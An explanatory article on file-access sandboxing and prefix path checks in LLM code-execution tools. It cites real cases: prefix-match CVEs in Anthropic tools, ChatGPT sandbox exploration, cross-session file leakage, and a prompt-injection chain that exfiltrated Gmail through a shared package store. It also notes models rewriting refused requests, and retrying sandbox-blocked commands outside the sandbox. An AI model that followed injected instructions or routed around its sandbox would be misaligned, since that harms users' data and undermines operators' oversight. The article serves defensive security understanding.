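# Sandboxing and path filtering in LLM code-execution environments: what file-access restrictions by prefix prevent

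## What is a code-execution environment, and which files does it have to protect?

A code-execution environment runs code written by a language model and has its own files, programs and limits. A language model by itself only produces text, and a small program adds up ten thousand rows faster and more reliably than a model can in prose. Many products therefore let the model write a program, then run it and return the output to the model. People use this to analyse spreadsheets, draw charts, convert documents and edit software.

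Most of these jobs involve opening files, so a product needs to limit which files the code may open. This limit is part of a sandbox, which is any mechanism that restricts what running code can read, change or contact. One common limit is a prefix rule, which allows or forbids access based on the directory at the start of a file's path. For example, a rule might let code open anything under `/workspace` but nothing under `/home/anna/.ssh`. How much the rule protects depends on which files the code could reach without it and which program checks paths against it.

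### From a request to an open file

Suppose someone uploads a file, `sales.csv`, and types "summarise this spreadsheet". In Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, a service for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model first produces a structured message that names a tool and contains a command, such as one that runs a short Python script. Anthropic's servers run the command and return the script's output, any error messages, and a number that indicates success or failure. The model then writes its summary, or fixes the script and tries again. The model never accesses the file directly. It requests a tool and the tool acts, which is why file controls matter, according to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a help-desk guide.

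The script is a program, a prepared sequence of instructions. Running it creates a process, which is one running instance of a program with its own memory. Under the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems (The Open Group, 2024), a process also has a working directory and a root directory, the two places from which a search for a file can begin.

To read data from the disk, a process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core program of the operating system that controls the hardware. To read the spreadsheet, the Python process makes a system call to open the file and passes the file's path. A path is a string that identifies a file, made of names separated by slashes, as in `/data/sales.csv`. The names before the last one normally refer to directories, which are files that list other files and directories by name.

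According to *path_resolution(7)*, a page of the Linux manual, the kernel turns the string into a file one name at a time. It starts at the process's root directory if the path begins with a slash, and otherwise at the working directory. It looks up the first name there, moves into that directory, and repeats until it reaches the last name. It also checks permissions along the way. These checks ordinarily depend on the user account the process runs under, not on who wrote the code. If this succeeds, the kernel gives the process a numbered handle, which the process uses to read the rows.

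Two processes can pass the same path to the kernel and get different files, because each can have a different root directory. Operators use this to give untrusted code its own small file tree, built with mounts. The manual page *mount(8)* describes all files on a Unix system as one big tree, and a mount attaches the file system on a device to a directory in that tree. An operator can give a process a tree that contains only Python, a few libraries and one uploaded spreadsheet.

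### Containers, virtual machines and user-space kernels

The host is the machine and operating system on which a sandbox runs. A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, other processes and the network, but they share the host's kernel. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including its own kernel. A program on the host, called the hypervisor, uses processor features to keep the two kernels separate.

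A user-space kernel, such as the open-source project gVisor, provides a similar separation. It runs as an ordinary program on the host, but handles the sandboxed code's system calls in place of the host kernel. For example, when a sandboxed process requests its process ID, gVisor looks it up in its own table without passing the call to the host kernel.

The number of kernels matters because every system call gives hostile code a chance to exploit a bug in the kernel that handles it. In an ordinary container, that is the host's kernel, while a virtual machine or gVisor puts a second kernel in between. Vendors use these terms loosely, so a product's label isn't enough to tell which design it uses. For example, the documentation for OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, a tool that runs Python for the company's models, describes a container as "a fully sandboxed virtual machine".

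### Hosted products and local agents

Both of these tools are hosted, so the environment runs on machines owned by the provider or a cloud company. The code has no access to the user's own disk, but it can open the user's uploads, the files it has generated, and the programs and libraries the provider installed. Park, in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, found the same arrangement in OpenAI's ChatGPT, which starts a container when a conversation needs to run code or receive a file.

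A local agent is a language-model program that runs on the user's own computer. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI, both built mainly for programming, are examples. The user doesn't need to upload a spreadsheet to a local agent, because it is already in a folder alongside the user's other files. The agent can open it with a built-in file tool, which reads the file inside the agent's own process, or with a shell command, which starts a new process such as Python. The University of Vermont warns that a control on one of these routes does not automatically cover the other.

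According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, coding agents run commands with the same permissions as the user. Since users may read their own keys, the kernel's ordinary permission check lets the agent's processes read them too.

A sandbox can still leave sensitive files readable. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can by default write only in the working directory but can read almost the whole computer, including credential files for cloud services and remote logins. The user can add a rule to block this read access.

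The same program can run in a hosted or a local environment. According to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*, Claude Code also runs in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, or in a container on the laptop with the project directory mounted inside. The container can hide the rest of the disk, but code inside it can still alter the project if the mount is writable. Developers can also give one model both a hosted environment and a shell on their own machine. Anthropic cautions that Claude sometimes confuses the two and assumes they share files.

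### The files at stake

A hosted product has to keep each customer's code away from the host's operating system, the software that runs the service, and the files of other customers, whose code may be running on the same hardware. The gVisor developers advise a separate sandbox for each customer, since anyone who takes control of the code in a sandbox gains access to everything the sandbox is allowed to reach.

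The user's uploads pose a different problem because the code has to open them to do its job. How long they stay exposed depends on the provider. OpenAI discards a container's data after 20 minutes without use, while Anthropic keeps it for up to 30 days, during which a later request can resume the work. Park describes how a single planted instruction in a ChatGPT session could start a background program that kept running and altered links in the user's documents, including documents added later. The program would have stayed in the directory where the product expects code to work, so a rule about other directories would not have stopped it. Park recommends limiting background processes and checking the integrity of files.

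A laptop holds more files that need protection. Wang and Zheng (2026) note in *Sandlock*, a paper on a Linux sandbox, that the agent works alongside the developer's editor, source code and SSH keys, the files that log a person in to other computers. Anthropic also lists SSH keys among the things a compromised agent could send to an outsider, and the University of Vermont is concerned about protected university data as well. NVIDIA's testers mention that developers often keep files of access tokens inside the project itself. A prefix rule that allows access to the whole workspace, the directory where the model is meant to read and write, also allows access to those tokens.

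Writing to files is also dangerous. Code can delete or corrupt somebody's work, and it can change files that other programs take instructions from, such as the start-up file that a shell runs whenever the user opens a terminal, or the agent's own settings. NVIDIA's testers want both protected, because a change to either can take effect later and outside the sandbox.

### Where unwanted requests come from

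An attempt to open a forbidden file can start with the user, with text someone planted in a document, or with the model.

Users are a threat mainly on hosted products, where anyone with an account can ask the model to run code that looks for the provider's files or another customer's. On a laptop, the user usually owns the files and has little reason to attack them. An employer may still want limits that staff cannot lift, and the University of Vermont explains that Claude Code lets an organisation set such limits.

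Anthropic defines prompt injection as an attacker's attempt to override or manipulate an assistant's instructions by inserting text. It can work because a model receives both its instructions and its data as text. For example, one cell of the spreadsheet might contain a sentence asking the model to include the contents of a private file in the summary. The person who asked for the summary is then the victim and may notice nothing.

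NVIDIA's testers rank this as the primary threat to coding agents. They say it can arrive in code repositories, proposed changes to them, a project's history, the instruction files that agents read at the start of a job, and replies from Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that offer tools to a model.

The model can also cause harm without an attacker. Wang and Zheng stress that agents routinely run code no human has reviewed, and give the example of an unintended command that deletes a whole directory. A model may also try to get around a limit because it blocks the task. When Claude Code's sandbox causes a command to fail, the model may try to rerun it outside the sandbox. Anthropic routes that request through the regular permission process, so the user must approve it.

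When a process tries to open a path, the kernel receives the same system call whether the request resulted from a curious customer, a spreadsheet containing malicious instructions, or a mistake.

### Where a file rule can live

A developer can block code from accessing a directory by writing a rule in the model's instructions, the program that offers the tool, or the operating system's settings. Each place has different information available for applying the rule.

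A file-access rule can be written into the instructions that the model receives with the conversation. The model then has the user's wording, the purpose of the task, and the content of any document it has opened, including text an attacker planted there. It has the path it wrote but no direct view of the file that path leads to, and its only information about what a script did is the script's output. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, such instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows.

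The tool program receives the model's call before anything runs. The call contains the tool's name and either a path or the text of a command. A tool-level check is one that this program makes before it opens the file. It can compare the path with a list of directories and look up on disk where the path leads. Claude Code does both, and it also extracts file names from shell commands it recognizes. If the command starts a Python script, however, the files that the script opens may not appear in the call. According to NVIDIA's testers, the application has no visibility into a process once control has passed to it.

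The operating system handles system calls, so the rules it enforces, which can be applied through Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, act on the file that a process is trying to open at that moment. They apply regardless of which program makes the request or how many other programs were involved in starting it, but they cannot take into account the conversation or the purpose of the request. Lecture slides from UT Austin present the layers as a stack, with permission rules at the tool level and the sandbox extending the boundary below them, and a product can use both at once.

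The operating system can apply these rules only to processes inside the sandbox, and products differ in what they run there. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation, the Codex sandbox covers the agent's built-in file operations and the commands the agent starts. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and their child processes, but the built-in file tools and MCP servers run directly on the host, according to Anthropic.

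## How do hosted products keep code away from the host's files?

A company that runs code on its own machines decides which files exist there, so it can leave out sensitive ones. The usual design is a disposable container or virtual machine that holds an operating system, some programming libraries and the user's uploads, but none of the host's files. The sandbox can then let the code open almost any path, because most paths lead to nothing that needs protection.

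The container has its own root directory, so a script that opens `/etc/passwd`, the file in which Linux lists user accounts, gets the container's list. No path inside the container leads to the host's `/etc/passwd` unless the operator has mounted it there. With a prefix rule, the forbidden file still has a path that the script can request, so the program that applies the rule has to check every request correctly.

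The provider keeps a template of the file tree, called an image, and starts each container from a fresh copy. If a script deletes the Python libraries or fills the disk, the provider throws the container away, and the damage doesn't carry over to the next one.

Protection then depends on other parts of the system. The provider has to keep its own secrets out of the image and decide which conversations may share a container. The boundary between container and host has to hold, and the services that carry uploads, packages and results across it must not carry anything else. Outsiders have been examining ChatGPT's environment since 2023, and the faults OpenAI later fixed mostly involved those services and the sharing of containers.

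### Claude's containers

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) distinguishes supervising what an agent does from limiting what it can do. The company warns that any probabilistic defence will miss some cases, and says it has put most of its effort into limits such as sandboxes, virtual machines and controls on outgoing traffic. Willison (2026), a software developer who tests and writes about these products, quotes the reasoning that "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated". This holds whether a user, an attacker or the model itself looks for them.

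In claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, code runs in a temporary gVisor container on isolated infrastructure and cannot reach the user's local files, according to information from Anthropic reported by InfoQ (2026). Willison welcomed the disclosure because vendors rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which leaves outsiders with little basis for trusting those sandboxes.

Researchers at Pluto Security examined Claude Managed Agents, an Anthropic service that runs Claude in cloud containers with a shell, file tools, web access and connections to MCP servers. Working inside their own sessions, they inspected certificates and decoded access tokens they found in environment variables. They credited the architecture with "genuine depth" but also reported some surprising gaps. Whether a token inside the container breaks Anthropic's rule about credentials depends on what the token gives access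 to. One that only identifies the current session to its own server would be of little use to someone who stole it.

### ChatGPT's container, seen from inside

OpenAI has published less about ChatGPT's sandbox, and Willison found the best account of it in the rules of OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Under those rules, running code inside the sandbox is "an intended product feature" and earns no reward. Anyone who believes they have run code outside it must send the operating system's description of itself. Inside the sandbox, that description shows a Linux kernel from 2016, and the process list shows a single user called `sandbox`.

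Park found that the container runs Debian 12, a version of Linux released in 2023, which is an odd match for the seven-year-old kernel it reports. A user-space kernel such as gVisor can report whatever version its developers chose, so OpenAI may be using one. This is an inference, since the quoted rule doesn't name the mechanism.

Park also mapped the programs inside the container. OpenAI runs the container with Docker, a common container tool, under Kubernetes, which starts and stops containers across many machines. A small web service in the container receives the user's uploads and returns finished files. It also receives Python code and passes it to a Jupyter kernel, a long-running Python process that can keep variables from one piece of code to the next. The Jupyter kernel is unrelated to the operating system's kernel. Uploads, generated images and other results go into `/mnt/data` by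 default.

Park could list the running programs directly, but inferred how OpenAI's servers connect to them from the functions that the web service offers. *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* also found this web service and traced its code to a directory named `.openai_internal`. Its author tried several times to connect from the container to the machine that was sending the requests, and every attempt failed. The author concluded that OpenAI's systems could connect in while practically nothing could connect out, and guessed that a Kubernetes firewall was responsible, though from inside the container a failed connection looks much the same whatever blocks it.

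The web service has to handle hostile uploads because users can send it anything. In June 2024, Park uploaded a spreadsheet with a specially made hyperlink, which caused an error in the Jupyter process when it read the file. The web service failed to handle the error, and the user saw only a generic message. OpenAI had fixed this by December 2024. No file leaked, but the case shows that a document can cause a failure in the software around the code before anyone asks the model to run a program.

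Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, found that by January 2026 ChatGPT's container could run shell commands directly, whereas previously it had to start them from Python. It could also run programs in ten more languages, including JavaScript, Go and Java. He found the same features in a free account but found no official documentation for any of them.

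Two of the additions bring outside material into a container that still had no general internet access. The first lets code install public software packages through a proxy server run by OpenAI. Willison worked this out from the container's settings, which pointed the package installers to an internal OpenAI address. The second is a tool that downloads a file from a web address and saves it in the container. ChatGPT described this tool when Willison asked, and he checked the description by having it fetch a file from a server whose logs he could read. The request came from Microsoft's Azure cloud.

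A download tool could also leak data, because an attacker might get the model to put private text into the address it requests. Willison had the model assemble an address, and the tool refused to fetch it because it had not appeared earlier in the conversation. He thought the restriction was sound but wanted a security specialist to test it more aggressively. Two months later, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported a different way for data to leave the same environment.

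Even a design that needs few path rules may need one where files leave the container. In July 2026, the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua reported that a researcher known as zer0dac had obtained a system file through ChatGPT's download service. The service accepted the requested path because it began with the path of a permitted file, although the full path led elsewhere. OpenAI rewrote the download process and fixed the flaw. The failed check exposed little because the file came from the sandbox and not from a server with personal data, but the same mistake in a tool running on a user's laptop could have exposed their keys.

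### The folder rules of 2023

The argument over what ChatGPT's code should be able to read began in May 2023, when only some users had the code interpreter. *Jailbreaking GPT-4′s code interpreter* reports what one of them found in about 20 hours of testing. GPT-4 told the user it was supposed to read, change and delete files only in two folders, `sandbox` and `mnt`, but its code could read nearly any file on the system and could also write and delete files outside those folders. The readable files included details of the machine's hardware and software. A folder with "internal" in its name held the program that handled requests to the sandbox.

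The tester, who said they had no security expertise, saw this as a failure of protection. An attacker could study the exposed program for bugs. The network addresses also allowed a rough estimate of how many machines OpenAI could run at once. The post concluded that OpenAI's measures would not stop a moderately determined tester, and that it is very hard to make a model follow any rule reliably.

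Someone who had helped work on the feature disputed the premise in the comments. This person wrote that OpenAI did not intend the model or the Python interpreter to be a security boundary, and that the machine held nothing private, including the code that ran the service. The commenter compared this to renting a virtual machine from Amazon, where customers aren't surprised that they can look around. The model's beliefs about folders were meant to guide it and discourage it from "messing up the machine". Some other limits kept users from accidentally disabling their own machines, while the lack of internet access protected other people. OpenAI had also left a note in the file system telling users that "it's expected that you can see and modify files on this system".

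Both sides agreed on what the code could open but disagreed about whether OpenAI had ever promised to block that access. The tester's main evidence for a promise was GPT-4's own description of its limits. Another commenter objected that a model's output can include made-up details about its environment. The tester, who had never seen the model's instructions, accepted that at least a third of the stated limits might be invented. The folder rule was probably not invented, since the reply included it as guidance.

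The reply is more convincing on the narrow question of the host's files, because the tester never reported finding a file that belonged to the host or to another customer, and had never noticed two users on one machine. The test does show that a folder rule does little to restrain code when it exists only in the model's instructions. GPT-4 often refused requests that went against its stated rules, but it often wrote the code when the request was changed slightly, and the operating system then ran it like any other code.

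Some commenters thought OpenAI had chosen correctly. One argued that a provider that lets strangers run arbitrary Python can't expect to constrain them much, so it should assume that they control the whole virtual machine. Another answered that security then depends entirely on the outer boundary, which has to be extremely good. The tester mostly explored inside that boundary, so the results don't settle how good it was. It is reassuring that OpenAI designed for a user with full control, but this doesn't show how well it implemented the design.

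### Are visible system files a flaw?

In November 2024, Figueroa, who worked on bug bounties for generative AI at Mozilla, described exploring ChatGPT's container in *Prompt Injecting Your Way To Shell* (Figueroa, 2024). ChatGPT had returned a "directory not found" error while helping him with some Python code. Curious about the error, he simply asked it to list files, and it returned the top level of the container's file tree. He then browsed `.openai_internal`, uploaded and ran a script, and moved files between directories.

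Figueroa prepared to claim a reward from OpenAI's programme, which paid up to $20,000, but then read that code execution inside the sandbox was out of scope. To qualify, he would have had to show an escape, for example by reading files on the host. His article explains this position with some sympathy, but in an interview for Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Exposes Its Instructions, Knowledge & OS Files*, he called the access "a pure design flaw". He argued that these were undocumented features and that what they revealed could one day help an attacker find an unknown bug and escape the sandbox. An OpenAI representative told Dark Reading that the company did not consider any of it a vulnerability, and said the research contained technical inaccuracies without specifying them.

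BleepingComputer, a technology news site, tested the sandbox for an article that Wancore reposted. Its reporters uploaded a script that searched for text files, and the sandbox blocked access to `/root`, the administrator's home directory, and `/etc/shadow`, where Linux stores scrambled passwords. Ordinary Linux permissions could explain this without any rule written by OpenAI, since Linux normally reserves both paths for the administrator and the code was running under an ordinary account. Even that restriction may no longer apply, because a directory listing from Willison's session in January 2026 shows new files owned by the administrator account, which suggests that his commands ran with administrator powers inside the container.

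The note from 2023 and the bounty rules suggest that OpenAI intended to give users this much access. BleepingComputer thought that unlikely, since a user who moves files around could corrupt the sandbox, but a corrupted sandbox matters little when the provider can start another.

According to the article, everything stayed inside the sandbox, and OpenAI appeared to have secured it adequately. This is fairly weak evidence that the boundary holds, because Figueroa said that for legal reasons he could not upload malicious scripts to try to escape, so neither he nor the reporters had tested the boundary much. His worry about an unknown bug is legitimate, but hiding a few directories would do little about it, because anyone with an account can run code in the container and look for bugs in its kernel layer without first reading OpenAI's files.

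Files that customers had uploaded themselves were a more immediate problem. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone sets up with their own instructions and reference documents, and can publish for others to use. Figueroa found that users could extract both the instructions and the documents. He told Dark Reading that people had put their organisations' confidential information into custom GPTs, believing others could not get at it. OpenAI's representative pointed to the warnings that creators receive, including one in the interface: "Files can be downloaded when Code Interpreter is enabled." OpenAI's design assumes that the container holds nothing secret, which is no longer true once a creator uploads a confidential document. Blocking access to the system directories would not protect these documents, because the code is meant to be able to open them.

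### Files shared between conversations

The 2023 tester also wrote a file in one conversation and read it in another, although GPT-4 said that conversations kept no memory. The person who had worked on the feature explained that OpenAI gave each user a single sandbox, so files could overlap when a user had several sessions open. They conceded that this was "a bit surprising" but saw no security impact. This view was reasonable at the time because the same person owned the files in both sessions.

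Custom GPTs, which OpenAI announced later in 2023, invalidated that reasoning. A user could now open a GPT with instructions written by a stranger, and code that followed those instructions ran in the user's single sandbox. Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI in early November 2023 and later described it on his blog, Embrace The Red, in *ChatGPT: Lack of Isolation between Code Interpreter sessions of GPTs*. If someone uploaded a spreadsheet of personal finances to ChatGPT and then opened a third party's GPT, that GPT could read or overwrite the spreadsheet.

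ChatGPT also copied a private GPT's reference documents into the shared space once that GPT used the code interpreter, and the user's other GPTs could then open them. Rehberger advised creators to switch off the code interpreter in any private GPT that held such documents.

Deleting a ChatGPT conversation did not delete the files uploaded to it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A New Era in LLM Security*, uploaded a file called `secret.txt` in one session, then closed and deleted that session. The file was still there when they opened a new session, even from another device. They point out that an honest user could leak data this way. If somebody uploads a few public datasets and asks ChatGPT to merge everything in `/mnt/data` into one document, the result may include a private file from a conversation the user thought was gone, and the user may then share it.

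A prefix rule would have allowed all of these reads, because every file was in `/mnt/data`, the directory where the code was supposed to work, and the path didn't identify the conversation or GPT a file belonged to. Embrace The Red proposed a separate container for every GPT session. Google's Bard, now Gemini, already seemed to separate chats this way, though Rehberger had only observed it from the outside.

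OpenAI confirmed that the report described a security problem but did not answer later questions about its status. Rehberger waited longer than the 90 days customarily given to vendors to act, then published. By then OpenAI had switched the code interpreter off by default for newly created GPTs. It fixed the underlying problem in May 2024. Six months later, Figueroa reported that when he shared a conversation, someone with a different account could access a file stored in the sandbox. In that case the user had at least chosen to share something, although few people would expect a link to a conversation to give access to files in the sandbox.

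Even when each session has its own container, the containers still share some services. In September 2026, Check Point Research reported that containers belonging to different ChatGPT accounts could exchange data through the internal service that supplied software packages. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* (2026), a container could attach text to an item in the package store, and containers from other accounts could read it. In the demonstration, the victim's ChatGPT session read hidden instructions there, retrieved email through the victim's connected Gmail account and sent it back the same way. The attacker first had to get the victim to use a prompt or a shared conversation that directed the session to the store.

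No file rule failed in this case, and neither container opened a file path in the other. OpenAI has since shut down the package server involved, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session*.

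## What does a prefix check compare, and when is its answer right?

A hosted product can leave sensitive files out of the container, but a local agent usually runs on a disk that already holds them. A program therefore has to check whether each path the model requests lies in an allowed directory. The obvious method is to test whether the requested path starts with the directory's path, and most programming languages have a built-in function that does this for any two pieces of text. In 2025, security researchers found that two of Anthropic's programs relied on this kind of test and could open files in directories the user had not allowed.

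### Characters and components

Call the directory that an allow rule names the allowed root. (It is unrelated to a process's root directory.) The simplest prefix check works on raw text:

1. Count the characters in the allowed root's path.
2. Take the same number of characters from the start of the requested path.
3. Allow the request if the two strings are identical, and refuse it otherwise.

Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* gives an example of how this fails. A user wants to give Claude access only to `/mnt/finance/data`, but `/mnt/finance` also contains a separate directory called `data-archived`. The check allows access to `/mnt/finance/data-archived` because its first 17 characters match the entire allowed root, and the check doesn't compare the hyphen that comes next.

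Adding a slash to the end of the allowed root fixes this error, because `/mnt/finance/data-archived` doesn't start with `/mnt/finance/data/`. But neither does `/mnt/finance/data`, so the check now rejects a request to list the allowed directory itself, and the program needs a second test for an exact match. The program also has to add the slash rather than rely on the user to type it, since functions that tidy up paths often remove it.

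A more reliable check compares whole names. A path's components are the names between its slashes, so the allowed root has three: `mnt`, `finance` and `data`. The check then works like this:

1. Turn both the allowed root and the requested path into canonical paths, the full paths that remain once the program has worked through any relative steps and links.
2. Split each canonical path into its components.
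3. Refuse the request if its path has fewer components than the allowed root.
4. Compare the components in order, and allow the request only if every component of the root matches.

These steps follow from a definition of containment. Let the root's components be r₁, …, rₘ and the components of the file's canonical path be c₁, …, cₙ. The file is inside the root if n ≥ m and cᵢ = rᵢ for every i from 1 to m. When n equals m, the path is the root itself. The archive fails this test at the third component, because `data-archived` and `data` are different names, even though both begin with `data`.

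The table shows how three checks handle five requests when the allowed root is `/mnt/finance/data`. Two of the requests contain `..`, which means the parent directory. None of the names is a symbolic link.

| Requested path | Inside the root? | Raw string | String with closing slash | Components after resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/mnt/finance/data/q1.csv` | yes | allow | allow | allow |
| `/mnt/finance/data-archived` | no | allow (wrong) | refuse | refuse |
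| `/mnt/finance/data` | yes | allow | refuse (wrong) | allow |
| `/mnt/finance/data/../payroll.csv` | no | allow (wrong) | allow (wrong) | refuse |
| `/mnt/finance/reports/../data/q1.csv` | yes | refuse (wrong) | refuse (wrong) | allow |

Splitting the paths into components would not get the two `..` requests right. The unresolved path to `payroll.csv` still starts with `mnt`, `finance` and `data`, although it leads out of that directory. The program has to resolve the path first, and it has to read the disk to do so correctly, because any of the names could be a symbolic link.

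The check must also resolve the directory named in the rule. On macOS, `/etc` is a symbolic link to `/private/etc`, so the canonical path of `/etc/hosts` is `/private/etc/hosts`, which a rule for plain `/etc` would never match. According to Anthropic, before version 2.1.268 of Claude Code, a deny rule that named a directory by its symbolic link did not apply to requests that used the directory's real location.

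Developers don't have to write all this themselves, because the official Python toolkit for MCP servers includes `safe_join`. This function combines a base directory with a requested path and, according to Model Context Protocol's *path_security*, raises an error if the resolved path is outside the base directory.

Rules that match the start of a command have the same boundary problem as rules that match the start of a path. In Claude Code, the rule `Bash(ls *)` covers the file-listing command `ls` with any options. Without the space, `Bash(ls*)` also covers `lsof`, which is a different program. The space marks the end of the command name, as a closing slash marks the end of a directory name.

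### The Filesystem server

The Filesystem MCP server gives a program such as Claude Desktop tools for reading and editing files on the user's computer, and the user lists the allowed directories in its settings. Rehberger read the source code and found that its path-checking function only tested whether the requested path started with the text of an allowed one. It did not require the allowed path to be a directory, so a user who followed the instructions and entered `/mnt/finance/data` would also have exposed a file such as `/mnt/finance/database.sqlite`.

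He reported this to Anthropic on 1 June 2025 and learned that the company was already tracking it. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate had reported it first. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2025-53110 in the CVE catalogue, a public list of known security flaws.

According to GitHub's advisory in OSV.dev, Google's database of flaws in open-source software, the flaw affected every version up to 0.6.2 and versions from 2025.1.14 until the fix in 2025.7.1 (*GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w*, 2025). In the older numbering, the advisory's text gives 0.6.3 as the first safe version, while OSV.dev's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) gives 0.6.4. Both list 2025.7.1 as fixed, so that is the sensible version to install. Anthropic had rewritten much of the server to support another feature, and Embrace The Red says that rewrite fixed the flaw. The same release fixed a companion flaw involving symbolic links, according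 to OSV.dev's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025).

GitHub rated the severity 7.3 out of 10, or "high". The flaw exposes a file only if its path begins with the text of an allowed path. The rating partly reflects this limit, since it records that an attack depends on particular conditions and some activity by the user. But matching paths can easily occur, because people often name a copy or an archive by adding a few characters to the original name.

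### The same mistake in Claude Code

Claude Code normally treats the directory it starts in as its working directory. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), versions below 0.2.111 decided whether a file was inside that directory by "using prefix matching instead of canonical path comparison". If someone started the program in `/home/anna/shop`, it could wrongly treat a file in `/home/anna/shop-old` as inside the working directory.

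To exploit this, an attacker needed a way to carry out a prompt injection and a neighbouring directory whose path began with the working directory's path, either one that already existed or one the attacker could create. Opening a stranger's repository may well expose a developer to prompt injection, so neither requirement is much of an obstacle on a computer that already has such a directory.

GitHub scored this flaw 7.7, or "high", while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 9.1, or "critical" (GCVE, 2025). They used different versions of the scoring system. The database also assumed that an attack needs no user involvement, whereas GitHub assumed that it needs some user involvement and particular conditions. GitHub's score fits the published description better. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the flaw in its August 2025 assessment.

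Beber reported this flaw too. Most users did not have to do anything, because Claude Code updates itself. According to OSV.dev's *GHSA-pmw4-pwvc-3hx2* (2025), Anthropic had also forced versions older than 1.0.24 to update by the time GitHub published the advisory. The Filesystem server's advisory, however, tells users to upgrade it themselves.

### Why one database withdrew its record

OSV.dev's entry for the Claude Code flaw, *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), is marked as withdrawn on 4 May 2026, with no reason given. A withdrawal can mean that a reported flaw turned out not to exist, but other databases still list this one. On 21 May, GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) still advised users to upgrade, and the copy at GCVE, with data from 22 October 2026, still listed the official CVE record as published.

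OSV.dev most likely withdrew the Claude Code record as part of routine database maintenance. It built the record from a file in Google Cloud Storage, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* says that when a record disappears from a source of that type, the database marks its own copy as withdrawn. A record might disappear because it falls outside the database's scope. Lowe (2026), in *Faster, Cleaner CVE Data*, writes that OSV.dev imports CVE records only when it can identify an open-source repository and match the affected versions to tags or commits in it. The Claude Code record lists its version range as "unresolved", whereas the record for the Filesystem server lists the exact commit that fixed the flaw.

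This is an inference, because OSV.dev has published the general policy but not the reason for this case. The practical effect is small. The database leaves withdrawn records out of its search results and its answers to most automated queries, but a separate entry for the same flaw, which OSV.dev took from GitHub's advisory, carries no withdrawal notice.

### Three conditions for a right answer

Both fixes change how the check compares paths. The check should determine whether a file is inside the allowed directory, but it starts with only a path. Even a perfect comparison gives the right answer about the file only under three conditions.

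The path that the program checks must name the file it then opens. ChatGPT's download service broke this condition when it approved a path by its prefix and then followed the rest of the path somewhere else. The condition can also fail when a program on the host checks a path and a process in a container opens it, since the same path can refer to different files in the two places. Anthropic says that Claude Code's tools for reading and writing files refuse a request if Claude Code can't work out where the path leads, for example because its links form a loop.

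A prefix check's answer is right only if nothing that affects the path changes before the program opens the file. In a check-to-use race, another process replaces a directory with a symbolic link just after the check, so the approved path could lead to a different file. Claude Code guards against this by confirming, when it opens the file, that the path still resolves to the location it approved. Caching earlier answers makes the problem worse, because the gap between check and use can grow from a fraction of a second to hours.

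Finally, every access must pass through the check. Claude Code's version history shows how hard it is to think of every route to a file. Since version 2.1.228, a rule against reading a file has also stopped the Write tool from changing it. Version 2.1.257 began checking files that a shell command receives through input redirection, and version 2.1.290 began checking images whose paths the user pastes into a prompt. A rule against reading a file still doesn't stop the notebook-editing tool from changing it, and Anthropic advises users to add a separate rule against editing. The rules also miss a command that searches a whole directory without naming the files in it.

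The last of the three conditions is the hardest for a file tool's author to guarantee. The tool can resolve its own paths carefully and check them again when it opens a file, but it can't control programs that don't use it.

### Allowlists and denylists

An allowlist permits what is on the list and refuses everything else. A denylist does the reverse. The difference matters most when a file has a second name that matches nothing on the list.

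Mistakes in a denylist tend to be harder to notice in ordinary use than mistakes in an allowlist. If the model requests a workspace file by an unfamiliar name that matches nothing on the allowlist, the check wrongly refuses the request. The job fails, someone notices, and a developer can fix the check. If the model requests a private key by a name that matches nothing on the denylist, the check wrongly allows the request. The file opens normally, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

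Claude Code's deny rules have failed in this way. According to OSV.dev's *GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996* (2025), an October advisory, the program did not account for symbolic links when it checked these rules, so it could read a file the user had denied if it had access to a link pointing to that file. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 2.3, or "low". In February 2026, GCVE (2026) listed another flaw with almost the same description, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.7. The second report suggests that the earlier fix had missed some cases.

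Anthropic has since designed deny rules to match more broadly than allow rules. An allow rule applies only if both the requested path and the resolved path match it, while a deny rule applies if either one does. A link inside the project that leads to an SSH key therefore fails the allow rule for the project and triggers the deny rule for the key. Deny rules also match directory names at more levels. An allow rule for `src/**` covers only the `src` directory directly under the current directory, but a deny rule for `secrets/**` covers every `secrets` directory at any depth below the current directory.

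Mistakes in writing the rules follow the same pattern. Claude Code treats a path that begins with a single slash as relative to a directory that depends on which settings file contains the rule, not as an absolute path. Anthropic gives the example of a user who denies `/secrets/**` in their personal settings, which protects a folder inside `~/.claude` and leaves the project's own `secrets` directory readable. Claude Code also accepts path rules for its Write tool but never matches anything against them, because it expects a rule for Edit. Either mistake will probably cause an unexpected request for approval if it is in an allow rule, but may produce no symptom in a deny rule.

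The two flaws from 2025 show one limit to the advantage of allowlists. Both checks used a list of allowed locations but let in files that should have stayed out, because they matched too many names and counted `data-archived` as a match for `data`. When a comparison matches too much, the usual pattern reverses, and an allowlist exposes files while a denylist only blocks more than it should. A denylist that used a raw string check for `/mnt/finance/data` would have blocked the archive as well, which is inconvenient but leaks nothing.

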